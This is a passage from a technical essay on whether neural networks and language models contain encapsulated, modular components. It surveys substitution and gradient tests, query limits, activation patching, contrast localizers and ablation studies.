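The scaled sum passes both tests with h = x₁ + 2x₂. The reweighted sum fails both, because no single number computed from x in advance would work in both contexts.

Additive separability, the property that f(x, z) = a(x) + b(z), is stricter than encapsulation but easy to confuse with it. If a function is additively separable, a given change in x adds the same amount to the output in every context. The scaled sum fails this test even though h does not depend on z. Changing x from (1, 0) to (1, 1) raises the output by 2 when z = 1 (from 1 to 3) and by 4 when z = 2 (from 2 to 6). A test for additive effects alone would therefore miss an encapsulated component whenever later stages scale its result by an amount that depends on context.

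### Separate modifiability

The psychologist Saul Sternberg worked out a related logic for experiments on people and animals. Sternberg (2001), in *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, defines two parts of a process, A and B, as modules if each can be changed without changing the other. To test for this, an experimenter varies two factors, F and G, and measures each part. The parts are likely to be modules if F changes the measure of A but not that of B, and G changes the measure of B but not that of A.

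All four findings matter. If F leaves B's measure unchanged, the measure may be too crude to register anything, and only showing that G changes it can rule that out. Similarly, finding that G does not affect A means little until G has been shown to affect something else.

In g(h(x), z), the two parts are the computation of h and the network's use of the result, and the factors are x and z. Changing x also changes what g receives, so Sternberg distinguishes the information a process works on from the way it works, and measures the way it works. For the scaled sum, the ratio of the output at z = 2 to the output at z = 1 measures how g works, and it is 2 for every x that gives a nonzero output. The ratio of the output for (1, 1) to the output for (1, 0) measures h, and it is 3 in every context where z isn't zero. In the reweighted sum, the ratio for (1, 1) to (1, 0) falls from 3 at z = 1 to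 2 at z = 2, so context changes how the inputs compare.

These ratios work only because the two parts of the scaled sum combine by multiplication. Sternberg's best-known method assumes addition. If a task has two stages, one after the other, the total reaction time is the sum of their durations, so a factor that slows only one stage should add the same number of milliseconds whatever happens to the other. An investigator who assumed addition for the scaled sum would find the unequal increases of 2 and 4 and might wrongly conclude that the two parts are not separate modules. When the only measure is of the whole process, as with a network's answer, an experiment usually tests the proposed modules and the combination rule together, so a failure doesn't show which was wrong.

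*How to discover modules in mind and brain* (2011), a reply to a later paper by Sternberg, adds that the reasoning predicts data from modules, whereas experimenters usually want to infer modules from data. Its subtitle includes the phrase "curse of nonlinearity". The substitution and gradient-rank tests avoid part of this difficulty because they assume no particular rule for g.

Sternberg sets aside Fodor's narrower notion of a module. Separate modifiability requires that each part can be changed without affecting the other. Encapsulation requires only that context not affect h, so h may still affect everything downstream. Sternberg mentions "partial modularity" for cases in which one part influences the other but not the reverse, which is closer to what Fodor had in mind.

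One of Sternberg's conditions is that the factors should change how a process runs without replacing it with a different one, which is hard to ensure with a language model. The long instruction that Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5 seemed to switch the model from recalling the usual answer to comparing the shapes in the picture. If so, the answers before and after the instruction come from different procedures, and a mismatch between them doesn't show whether either procedure is closed.

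### A working version for formulas

Software already exists that applies the gradient test to trained networks. *AI Feynman 2.0* (Udrescu, Tan and colleagues, 2020) describes software for recovering a formula from a table of measurements, such as the formula for kinetic energy from data on mass and velocity. The software first trains a network to predict the last column of the table from the others, then runs numerical experiments on the network to look for six kinds of structure. One of these, "generalized symmetry", is exactly the form g(h(x), z). Additive separability is listed separately.

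For a given x, the program computes the gradient in many contexts and rescales each one to length 1, which leaves only its direction. It then scores how much the directions vary:

V = 1 − max over μ of the average of (μ · v)²

Here v runs over the rescaled gradients, and μ is the unit vector that fits them best. Perfect agreement gives 0. The scaled sum scores 0 in any set of contexts where z isn't zero. The reweighted sum scores only 0.026 at z = 1 and z = 2, because its gradients there, (1, 2) and (2, 2), point in fairly similar directions. At z = 1 and z = −4 its gradients are at right angles, and it scores 0.5, the worst possible value for two inputs. A function that isn't encapsulated can therefore come close to passing if the contexts are too similar, so an investigator needs contexts that are as different as possible.

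The program searches for the inputs that belong to x on its own, by trying every set of up to three variables and choosing the one with the lowest median score as the most promising. Once it has a candidate for h, it tests it with a form of substitution, moving from a data point to another point with the same h and checking whether the output stays the same. With random noise of standard deviation 0.1 added to the measurements, the method still found the correct formula for 73 of 100 physics problems.

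This success concerns functions with a few input variables, whereas a picture has thousands, far too many for a search over sets of them. More fundamentally, the network in *AI Feynman 2.0* is a stand-in for the data. It has four hidden layers of between 64 and 128 units, and the method doesn't check whether any of those units compute h. The program discovers that the function has a certain form, which helps in finding the formula but doesn't show how the network computes the function.

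### Adapting the tests to text and to noisy answers

Text doesn't vary smoothly. No word lies a hundredth of the way from "cat" to "dog", so the gradient of an answer with respect to a word doesn't exist. (It is possible to take gradients with respect to the numbers that stand for each word inside a model, but that requires access to the model.)

Substitution is easier to apply to language models. Suppose a language model contains an adder that receives two numbers and returns only their sum. "17 + 25" and "20 + 22" both make 42, so the model should treat them as interchangeable when a prompt asks for the sum, for double the sum, or whether the sum exceeds 40. The reference context should be the request for the sum. "Is the sum even?" would not work, because 42 and 44 get the same answer even though doubling them gives different results.

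A mismatch can also be misread. The answer to "Are both numbers odd?" is yes for 17 and 25 but no for 20 and 22. This question isn't about the sum, and the model can read both numbers straight from the prompt. The output then has the form g(h(x), x, z), where x also affects the answer without going through the adder. A failed test therefore shows that the network uses more from x than h(x), but not that it lacks a closed component that computes h. Before the test, the investigator has to decide in which contexts the output should depend on x only through the component's result.

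The order of the text also matters. In most transformers that generate text, the computation at each word can use only that word and the words before it. If the warning comes after the problem, it can't affect the activations at the words of the problem, whatever the model has learned. The model's design isolates those activations from the warning, but there are a great many of them, so this is a case of a wide h and tells us almost nothing. A test of learned structure therefore has to put the contrary information before the problem.

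Short answers create a different problem, because a yes or no can distinguish at most two values of a quantity. The probability of "yes" is much more informative, because two inputs that both get "yes" may get it with different probabilities, such as 0.6 and 0.95. Some services report these probabilities. With others, the investigator has to estimate them by repeating the same input many times.

Repeated answers vary, so even two interchangeable inputs will rarely get identical shares. The usual statistical test is unsuitable here because it starts from the assumption that there is no difference, so with a small sample almost any two inputs will pass as interchangeable. Sternberg suggests the equivalence tests that statisticians developed for comparing drugs, which start from the opposite assumption. The investigator first sets the largest difference that can be ignored, and the data must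 then rule out anything larger. Suppose the limit is 5 percentage points and a model says "yes" to each of two inputs about half the time. With 100 answers to each input, the uncertainty in the difference is about 12 points either way, so the test can't succeed. It takes about 540 answers to each input, even if the two observed shares are equal.

The gradient test can use a table instead of gradients. Each row is a probe input, each column is a context, and each entry is a score for the answer, such as the logarithm of its probability. For the inputs (1, 1), (3, 0) and (1, 0) at z = 1 and z = 2, the scaled sum gives the rows (3, 6), (3, 6) and (1, 2), which have rank 1 because they are multiples of one another. The reweighted sum gives (3, 4), (3, 6) and (1, 2), which have rank 2. A low rank means that a few numbers per probe input can reproduce the whole table. But a high rank doesn't rule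 out encapsulation, since the function (h + z)² produces tables of rank 3 from a single number h.

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) studied tables like this in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*. They combined up to 10,000 opening passages with up to 10,000 continuations and recorded the probabilities that various open models assigned to possible next words after each combination, keeping the 50 most likely words for each continuation. The entries are logarithms of these probabilities, shifted so that they average zero over the vocabulary. Low-rank matrices approximated the tables well. This structure is absent at the start of training and emerges early. The team also used it to generate text. They wrote the row for a prompt as a weighted sum of the rows for unrelated or nonsensical prompts, then combined the model's outputs on those other prompts with the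 same weights and got a coherent continuation of the original prompt.

These results make a low rank weaker evidence for a special component, because if the table for ordinary passages already has a low approximate rank, the table for probe inputs will too. A low rank for probe inputs is more informative if control inputs of similar length and variety have a clearly higher one. Choosing the cut-off also takes judgement, because the approximation error falls steadily as a power law in the rank and doesn't suddenly drop to zero.

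### What substitution implies for the illusions

In Watanabe's study, models answered differently about the same picture depending on whether the question was about appearance or physical fact. The picture almost certainly affected the answer through more than a single number, the apparent difference in length. If that number were the only influence, two lines without fins, one of them really longer, could be drawn to get the same answers as the Müller-Lyer figure when the question was about appearance. Both drawings would then have the same apparent difference, so they would also get the same answers when the question was about fact. But the models nearly always called the illusion's lines equal when asked for the fact, and they could detect real differences in drawings without fins.

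So either h contains more than apparent length, perhaps including the presence of the fins, or information from the picture reaches the answer by a second route. The model could still have a closed component that computes apparent length, but it must also take other information from the picture. The same is true of people, who give the same pair of answers. Nobody has run the experiment with exactly matched drawings.

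### Behaviour that no one has tested

Any finite set of queries leaves some behaviour untested. *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (Moore, 1956) makes this precise for machines that have a finite number of internal states and produce an output at each step. For any such machine and any finite experiment on it, there is another machine that behaves differently but would have given the same results. The second machine could imitate the first until the experiment ends and then do something else.

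An upper limit on the number of states helps because it limits how long such an imitation can last, but the experiment may still be too long to run. A machine that works like a combination lock gives the same response until it receives one particular sequence. With ten symbols and a sequence of eight, there are 100 million possibilities. No input-output experiment of any length can distinguish two machines that always behave alike, even if they differ inside.

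The trading firm Jane Street built a neural network of this kind as a puzzle. The designers chose the weights by hand so that the network would output 0 for almost every text, including the sample input "vegetable dog". They published the weights along with the puzzle, and the student whose solution the firm describes got started by reading them. All were whole numbers, which showed that no one had trained the network. The last two layers turned out to compare 16 computed values with 16 stored ones. For a computed value v and a stored value s, they calculate

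ReLU(v − s − 1) − 2·ReLU(v − s) + ReLU(v − s + 1)

where ReLU is a common rule that replaces negative numbers with 0. For whole numbers, the result is 1 if v equals s and 0 otherwise. The final unit adds up the 16 results and subtracts 15, so it gives 1 only when all 16 values match. Each value is a byte, with 256 possibilities. If the earlier layers spread their results evenly, a random input would succeed about once in 3.4 × 10³⁸ attempts.

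The network would pass both tests above, because all inputs give the same output in every context anyone is likely to try, and every gradient is zero. A pass is therefore informative only if the output varies with x, which is why Sternberg requires each measure to respond to something. A flat response also hides the most interesting part of this network, a comparison with a fixed stored value that no wording of the input could change.

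### Identical behaviour, different parts

Knowing a network's output for every input is not enough to determine its internal structure. For example, suppose two linear networks each have two inputs, x and z, two hidden units and two outputs. In the first, the hidden units hold x and z, and each output copies one of them. In the second, the hidden units hold x + z and x − z, and the outputs are half their sum and half their difference. Both networks therefore output x and z for every input. For x = 5 and z = 2, the hidden units hold 5 and 2 in the first network and 7 and 3 in the second, but both networks output 5 and 2.

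The same thing happens in any network made of two linear layers. If W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices of the layers and A is any matrix with an inverse, then

W₂W₁ = (W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁)

In one version of the small network, an invertible map A mixes the two hidden units, and its inverse unmixes them before the output. Changing the context z changes both units in this version, but only one unit in the unmixed version. The two versions give the same output for every input, so input-output queries cannot distinguish them.

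If a component can be a direction in activation space, the mixed network in this example still contains the closed component, spread over both hidden units, because the sum of the two units is always 2x, whatever the context. The example therefore shows that queries can't locate a component in particular units, but not that they can't reveal its existence.

The scaled sum is a harder case because a network could compute (x₁ + 2x₂)·z by calculating x₁·z and x₂·z separately, then adding the first product to twice the second. This network would pass the substitution and gradient-rank tests perfectly, but both products depend on the context z, and x₁ + 2x₂ can't be recovered from the products alone. The input (1, 1) at z = 2 and the input (2, 2) at z = 1 both give the products 2 and 2, although x₁ + 2x₂ is 3 for the first input and 6 for the second. The function therefore has the encapsulated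 form even though the network has no encapsulated component between its inputs and its output. Passing the tests can't establish that a narrow component exists, although failing them can rule one out as the only route from x to the answer.

### Recovering the weights from queries

Real networks are nonlinear, which makes their structure easier to recover. A network with ReLU units computes a function made of flat pieces joined at creases. Each crease marks the inputs at which some unit switches on or off. Rolnick and Körding proved in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) that the pattern of creases often determines the whole network, including the number of layers and the weights.

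For example, the single unit ReLU(2x − 4) is 0 up to x = 2 and then rises with a slope of 2. Queries can find the bend by repeatedly narrowing the interval in which the slope changes, and the bend's position and the slope beyond it describe the unit almost completely. Queries can't distinguish ReLU(2x − 4) from 2·ReLU(x − 2), because the smaller weight going into the unit is balanced by a larger one coming out. In every ReLU network, units can be rescaled this way, or reordered within a layer, without changing the output. They generally can't be mixed freely as in the linear example, because ReLU(x + z) and ReLU(x − z) don't contain the same information as ReLU(x) and ReLU(z).

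The crease of a first-layer unit is a straight line when the network has two inputs, a plane when it has three, and a hyperplane when it has more. The crease of a unit in a later layer bends wherever it crosses the crease of an earlier unit, and the amount of bending reveals the weight between the two units. The method searches for creases along random lines, fits a plane to each crease near the point where it was found, and checks whether the crease still follows that plane far away. If it does, the unit belongs to the first layer. In experiments, the method recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of networks with two.

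The proof requires that the creases of connected units cross, and that each crease separate pieces on which the network computes different linear functions. *Universal Joint Approximation of Manifolds and Densities by Simple Injective Flows* (2021) points out that there is no known simple way to check the second condition, even with access to the weights. Rolnick and Körding also show that some ReLU networks have symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling, and that these networks aren't vanishingly rare. The method fails wherever the puzzle network's output is flat, because there are no creases to find there. The proof also doesn't cover transformers, whose attention steps use a different kind of calculation.

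Even if the recovery succeeded, the investigator would have only a full list of weights, which is where the Jane Street puzzle begins. The investigator could then run the network, look at any unit, and check whether a proposed component responds to context, but someone would first have to propose the component. The puzzle's solver had help from whole-number weights and a layer that visibly consisted of three repeated blocks, because people had designed the network. In an ordinary trained network, nearly every unit has a path from every part of the input, and the weights aren't already divided into parts.

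### Many explanations of one network

For very small networks, researchers can measure exactly how far the weights fall short of determining a unique set of parts. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then listed every circuit, meaning every subset of units and connections that links inputs to output, and ran each as a separate network. Eighty-five of these circuits computed XOR perfectly.

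For each such circuit, the team looked for ways to interpret its units as logic gates. They counted an interpretation as valid if the gates' inputs and outputs always matched the activations. The circuits had about 536 valid interpretations each on average, and more than 45,000 in total.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, from an algorithm to the units. There are several ways to compute XOR, for example "either one, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". They took two such algorithms and looked for groups of units that tracked the intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed the activations of those units and checked that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so by this standard the same network implements both.

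Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of valid readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches between algorithms and units rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one valid reading, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one match. A network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones also had many explanations, with 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers, which are tiny.

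The counts probably exaggerate the difficulty. XOR has only four possible inputs, so an explanation has little behaviour to match. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, then did not change significantly. A language model performs far more tasks, which might constrain explanations more tightly, although it has far more units too. The standard for a circuit is also lenient. A subset of units counts if it gives the right answers when everything else is removed, even if the full network relies on other units. Some of the 85 circuits may be redundant routes to the same answer, which can coexist in one network. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, under which an explanation must also justify excluding the rest of the network.

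Méloux and colleagues raise the possibility that rival explanations may be harmless if the one chosen predicts what the network will do and allows someone to control it. That is reasonable for an engineer who wants to remove a behaviour. Rival explanations matter more for a claim about encapsulation, which is supposed to describe how the network works. Even so, the claim can hold without a unique explanation, as long as every valid explanation includes some part that computes its result without influence from the context. The explanations could still differ about which gates that part contains. Méloux and colleagues did not test for this, but in networks as small as theirs it would be possible to check every explanation for such a part, which is easier than choosing among them.

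## Finding the units behind the answer and removing them

Finding the units that compute an answer requires access to the network itself, because queries can't identify them. With that access, an investigator can record every activation on a probe input, change any of them and run the remaining layers again. The main difficulty is the number of candidates, since a large language model can have more than a million neurons. Researchers narrow them down with contrast localizers, which select units that respond differently to probe and control inputs, or with activation patching, which selects units where changing the activation changes the answer.

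### Units that respond and units that matter

Neuroscientists developed the contrast localizer to find regions of the brain. They scan people during two tasks that differ mainly in the ability of interest, such as reading sentences and reading lists of made-up words, and keep the regions that are more active when that ability is in use. For a network, the investigator records each unit's activation on a set of probe inputs and a set of control inputs and computes a t-value:

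t = (mean on probes − mean on controls) / √(variance on probes / number of probes + variance on controls / number of controls)

Dividing by the spread favours units that respond consistently. With ten inputs in each set, a unit that averages 2.0 on the probes and 1.5 on the controls, with a variance of 0.25 in both, gets a t-value of 2.2. A unit that averages 10 and 9, with a variance of 16 in both, gets only 0.56, although the gap between its averages is twice as large.

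The investigator then keeps the units with the highest values, often the top 1 percent. These units carry information about the difference between probes and controls, but later layers may never use it. Vo and colleagues found the same problem in a model that nearly always answered "four", even though their linear probe could detect the fifth leg from the model's last layer.

Activation patching tests whether the network uses a unit. It starts from a minimal pair, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". The investigator runs both problems, saves the activations, and runs the second problem again with one neuron set to the value it had on the first. If the output shifts towards 101, the answer to the first problem, that neuron carries part of what distinguishes the two problems, and later layers use it. Researchers usually measure the shift as the change in the difference between the network's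 scores for the two answers. Each neuron needs its own run, so testing every neuron in Mistral Large, which has 123 billion weights, would take about 2.5 million runs.

Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once:

attribution = (activation on original − activation on alternative) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the gap between the two scores changes as the neuron's activation changes. One backward pass through the network gives it for every neuron. Three invented neurons show how the formula works:

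| Neuron | Activation on 86 + 15 | Activation on 86 + 16 | Difference | Gradient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| B | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| C | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 4.0 | 0.4 |

If the three neurons are equally variable, a contrast localizer would rank A first, because A responds most strongly to the change of problem. Attribution patching ranks A last, because the output hardly depends on it, and scores C four times as high as A even though C barely responds to the change.

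The formula assumes that the output changes linearly with the activation, which is often false. If the score is the square of an activation, moving the activation from 1 to 3 raises the score by 8, but the gradient at 1 is 2, so the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add a term for the curvature, which in this example supplies the missing 4. They found that most of the curvature comes from the layers after the neuron, so a correction based on the neuron's own activation rule made the estimates worse. Applying the full correction in five small steps reduced the error on Llama-3.1-8B by up to 82 percent.

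The size of the error depends on the network. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares attribution patching with exact patching in two models that control robots. The correlation between the two methods was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7. In π0.5, attribution patching predicted that changes of direction would have the largest positive effect of any kind of change, but exact patching gave a negative effect. The error can also be concentrated in a few components. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that four components of GPT-2 accounted for 80 percent of the error, so measuring a handful of components exactly could remove most of it.

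The scores also depend on the choice of formula. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, applied two refined versions of attribution patching to the same examples and found a mean rank correlation of only 0.36 between the scores. For a single task, the two sets of selected neurons had an overlap of 0.16. High-scoring neurons are therefore only candidates until exact patching or ablation confirms them. Even exact patching can miss neurons that affect the output if it tests them one at a time. For example, if the output depends on the maximum of two equal activations, lowering either one alone changes nothing, but lowering both would.

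### Two groupings of the same units

The difference between responding and mattering was already clear in much smaller networks. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, trained more than 300 networks to recognise handwritten digits and asked which units in a layer belong together. They measured how similar two units are in eight ways. Four of the measures are "upstream", meaning that they depend on how inputs drive the units. The simplest is the covariance of two units i and j over K inputs:

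upstream similarity = |Σₖ (hᵢ(xₖ) − h̄ᵢ)(hⱼ(xₖ) − h̄ⱼ)| / (K − 1)

Here hᵢ(xₖ) is the activation of unit i on input k, and h̄ᵢ is its average. The other four measures are "downstream" and depend on how the units drive the output. One of them compares the effects of the two units on each output yₘ:

downstream similarity = |Σₖ Σₘ (∂yₘ/∂hᵢ)(∂yₘ/∂hⱼ)| / K

Suppose two units both have activations of 1, 2 and 3 on three images. Their covariance is 1, the highest possible for units that vary this much. But if one unit raises only the score for "3" and the other raises only the score for "8", they affect different outputs, so every product in the downstream formula is 0.

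For each measure, an algorithm grouped a layer's units so that similarity was high within groups and low between them. The upstream measures produced similar groups to one another, as did the downstream measures, but the upstream and downstream groups had little in common. Lange and colleagues had expected all eight measures to agree. Wider and deeper networks gave the same result, and training brought the upstream and downstream groups only slightly closer together. Handwritten digits may be a poor test, since it isn't obvious that recognising them divides into separate jobs. The two kinds of grouping might agree better on a task that does.

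In most of these networks, dropout raised the modularity scores more than the other training methods did, because it made units behave like near-copies of one another. Lange and colleagues suggest that this may explain why Filan's team, in the work on structural clusters described earlier, found networks trained with dropout more clusterable. Units that duplicate one another can form a cluster without being a component in the sense used here.

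### A language network that was easy to find

The contrast localizer has had one striking success in language models. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models 240 sentences of twelve words and 240 strings of twelve made-up words, all taken from brain research. They recorded the output of every layer and ranked the units by t-value. In ten of the models, they then set the top units to zero and compared the damage with that from zeroing an equal number of random units.

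Removing 0.125 percent of the units lowered scores on three language tests. The drop had an effect size (the difference divided by the spread of the scores) of 0.8, compared with 0.1 for removing random units. With 1 percent removed, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", but it still produced "jumps over the lazy dog" after random units were removed.

Damage this severe shows that the units matter, but it is weaker evidence that they matter only for language, because a model that can't produce words would fail almost any written test. The same method also worked less well for other abilities, finding specialised units in only three of the ten models with a localizer for reasoning and four with one for social inference.

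*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) tested those two abilities on a larger scale, in 11 language models and 5 vision-language models with 3 to 90 billion weights. Its social localizer contrasts ten stories in which someone holds a false belief with ten in which a photograph shows an outdated scene. Both kinds of story involve a record that no longer matches the world, but only the false-belief stories require thinking about a mind. The mathematical localizer contrasts sums using numbers between 100 and 200 with sums using numbers up to 20. The team removed the top 1 percent of units, the bottom 1 percent or a random 1 percent, then tested the models on three sets of questions about false beliefs and three sets on mathematical and visual reasoning.

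Removing the top units did not do significantly more harm than removing the others. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, removing the bottom units did significantly more harm than removing the top or random ones. The localizers also failed to separate the two abilities, because removing the "mathematical" units lowered accuracy on all three sets of false-belief questions more than removing the "social" units did.

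Jamaa and colleagues ranked units by signed t-value, which puts units that respond much more strongly to the control inputs at the bottom. The bottom units may therefore not be the least active ones, although the paper describes them that way. For the mathematical localizer, they would be units that respond more strongly to easy sums than to hard ones. Such units could well be useful for mathematics, so removing them is not a fair control. The contrast is also doubtful because hard and easy sums both require addition, so subtracting the responses to one from the responses to the other may remove the ability that the investigator wants to find. Jamaa and colleagues recommend broader sets of stimuli.

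In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) dealt with both problems in 20 language models. They generated 1,400 stories and questions based on brain research and chose as controls the units whose t-values were closest to zero. Averaged over all models and localizers, removing the social units lowered accuracy on social tasks by 0.25 on the scale of their statistical model, 0.06 more than removing the control units did. So there is a specific effect, but removing units that had shown no preference caused about three quarters as much damage.

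The units were not exclusively social either. Removing them hurt performance by a similar amount on tests of pragmatic understanding, such as working out what a speaker means but doesn't say, and on keeping track of objects in a story. Most of the specific effect came from localizers that used stories about false beliefs and economic games. The team had expected a localizer about communicative intentions to be especially relevant, but it didn't produce this effect.

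### Forty-six tasks in six models

The strongest evidence for specialised units comes from attribution patching. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied six models with 24 to 123 billion weights. They assembled 46 tasks in four domains taken from research on separate networks in the human brain: 8 on language, 20 on formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), 9 on physical reasoning and 9 on social reasoning.

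Each task consists of minimal pairs. In the grammatical agreement task, changing "the keys" to "the key" changes the correct verb from "are" to "is". In a physical task, replacing a hollow rubber duck with a heavy iron chain changes "floats" to "sinks". The team kept only pairs in which the model answered both versions correctly. It then computed the attribution of every neuron at the last position before the answer, summed the scores over all pairs in a task, and selected the top 0.1 percent of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model.

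Overlap here means the number of neurons two tasks share divided by the number that at least one of them uses. It averaged 12.9 percent for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0 percent for tasks in different domains. For two sets of 2,000 neurons, that is about 460 and 120 shared neurons. Two random sets of that size, drawn from two million neurons, would share about two, so even tasks in different domains share far more neurons than chance would produce.

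An algorithm that sorted the tasks into four groups by overlap nearly reproduced the four domains. The agreement score was 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is expected by chance.

To test whether these neurons matter, Han and colleagues found the top neurons for one task and interfered with them during another. They ran the second task's original problem but gave those neurons the values they would have on its alternative version, whose answer is different. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not. The effect varied a good deal between domains:

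| Domain | Loss on other tasks in the same domain, six models | Loss on tasks in other domains, six models | Loss in the same domain when neurons are set to zero, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

The average of 25.9 points depends heavily on formal reasoning, which has the most tasks and so supplies about two thirds of the same-domain pairs. Giving each domain equal weight lowers the average to 19.1. Several of the formal tasks are also very similar, such as the same kind of sum written in digits and in words. For social reasoning, the difference between the same-domain and cross-domain losses was not statistically significant across the six models.

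The last column, from Qwen2.5-32B, shows that the size of the loss depends heavily on how the neurons are disrupted. Replacing their values with those from the alternative problem lowered performance on formal reasoning by 32.9 points, while setting them to zero lowered it by only 6.2. Values from the alternative problem give the model evidence for a wrong answer, whereas zeros only remove evidence. The neurons are still specialised, since zeroing them lowered performance in other domains by only 0.7 points. But the model can evidently solve most formal problems without the neurons that attribution patching ranks highest, presumably because other units carry some of the same information.

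The separation between domains is also sharpest among the highest-ranked neurons. When the team widened the selection from the top 0.05 percent of neurons to the top 5 percent, overlap within domains rose from 12.8 to 14.1 percent, while overlap across domains rose from 2.4 to 10.2 percent.

To check whether the tasks rather than the models' reasoning had produced the pattern, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2, a small older model that can do the language tasks but not the others. It answered both members of a pair correctly in 77 percent of language pairs and in 3 to 9 percent of pairs in the three reasoning domains, usually because it gave the same answer to both. Its same-domain overlap exceeded its cross-domain overlap by an effect size of 0.37, compared with at least 0.68 in each large model. Without the language tasks, GPT-2's effect size fell to 0.17. This suggests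 that specialised neurons for reasoning appear only in models that can reason. But GPT-2 also differs from the large models in size and training, so comparing one large model before and after it learned the tasks would be more convincing.

The other check tested whether neurons that respond to topic could produce the same four groups, since social problems mention people and feelings, and physical problems mention objects and materials. The team measured the similarity of the tasks' prompts in four ways, from shared words to sentence meaning, and sorted the tasks again by each measure. Agreement with the four domains ranged from 0.04 to 0.39, well below the 0.78 for neuron overlap. Belonging to the same domain still predicted neuron overlap after the team accounted for each kind of similarity. This effect was weakest after accounting for sentence meaning but remained significant, so topic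 may explain part of the pattern.

These comparisons used only the prompts, so the answers could still explain the results. The attribution scores come from the position just before the answer, where some neurons may promote particular words. Arithmetic tasks would then share neurons that promote numbers, and emotion tasks would share neurons that promote words such as "joyful". The GPT-2 results don't rule this out, because a model that prefers the same answer for both members of a pair is unlikely to use such neurons differently on the two. Some formal tasks have ordinary words as answers, so comparing the arithmetic tasks with only those tasks would help test this explanation.

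### Why one search succeeded and another failed

Han's and Jamaa's results look contradictory because the two teams looked for different things. Jamaa's localizer selects units that respond to a kind of problem, whereas Han's method selects neurons that help determine the answer. In the invented example above, Jamaa's method would pick neuron A and Han's would pick B. Their inputs also differ. The two inputs in each of Han's pairs differ in a detail that changes the answer, so most of what they share cancels out. Jamaa compares false-belief stories with stories about photographs, which differ in many ways unrelated to minds.

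Differences in the experiments probably widened the gap. Han set individual neurons inside the layers to misleading values, whereas Jamaa zeroed units in the layers' outputs, which feed into all later layers. Han also tested related tasks built in a similar way. Jamaa's localizer stories and test questions came from separate collections, so any unit tied to the wording of the stories would have been no use in answering the questions.

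The findings on social reasoning conflict less than they first appear to. Jamaa found no specific effect and Tsvilodub found a small one. Han found a weaker effect for social reasoning than for the other three domains, at 1.5 points in the model where the team set units to zero. All three results are consistent with social reasoning relying on many units, few of which are dedicated to it.

AlKhamissi's language result shows that a contrast localizer can find units that matter. It used the same kind of unit as Jamaa and also removed units by setting them to zero. Sentences and strings of made-up words differ so much that the model probably needs many of the units that respond to the difference. How closely the contrast matches the ability being studied may therefore matter as much as the method. Applying both methods to the same pairs in the same model, and removing equal numbers of units,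 would separate these explanations. The experiment would be fairly simple, but no one has done it yet.

### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists have long used selective damage as evidence for separate parts of the mind. If one patient loses the ability to speak but can still do sums, speech might just be harder and so suffer first from any damage. A second patient who can speak but can't do sums rules out that explanation. Together the two patients show a double dissociation, in which damage in one place impairs task 1 but spares task 2, and damage in another place does the reverse.

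Han and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-32B to compare two rubber bands, one of which had spent several days in a hot car. When they set the top language neurons to zero, the model described the physics correctly but made grammatical errors. When they instead set the top physical-reasoning neurons to zero, it wrote grammatical sentences with wrong physics. This is a single question, and the team removed the top 5 percent of neurons to make the effect visible, but the averages over all tasks are consistent with this result. Interfering with language neurons lowered scores in other domains by about 0.5 points, and interfering with the other domains' neurons lowered language scores by about 0.4 points.

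But a double dissociation doesn't require separate modules. The psychologist David Plaut showed this in *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995) with a small network that read words through their meanings. Connections from spelling to meaning produced a rough meaning for each word, and a loop of "clean-up" units then moved it towards the nearest meaning the network had learned. Concrete words such as "bed" had more features of meaning than abstract ones, so the loop learned to support them more strongly.

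Damage to the connections from spelling to meaning hurt abstract words more, because the loop could still repair the concrete ones. Severe damage to the loop hurt concrete words more, because they had come to depend on it. Both kinds of word used both parts of the network, although the errors alone might suggest a separate module for each kind. Plaut also found that lesions of the same size in the same place could have quite different effects, which is a reason not to rely on a single damaged network.

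Han's team also directly measured how much the two sets of neurons overlap, which makes the case for separate neurons stronger than a double dissociation alone would. But neurons that mostly differ between two domains could still be parts of one process that both domains use in different proportions.

### Why specialisation is not enough

Ablation shows which abilities rely on a component, but encapsulation concerns which information affects the component's own computation. Suppose a group of units computes the reweighted sum, x₁·z + 2x₂, and only arithmetic uses it. Removing the group would ruin arithmetic and nothing else, even though the context z changes the group's result.

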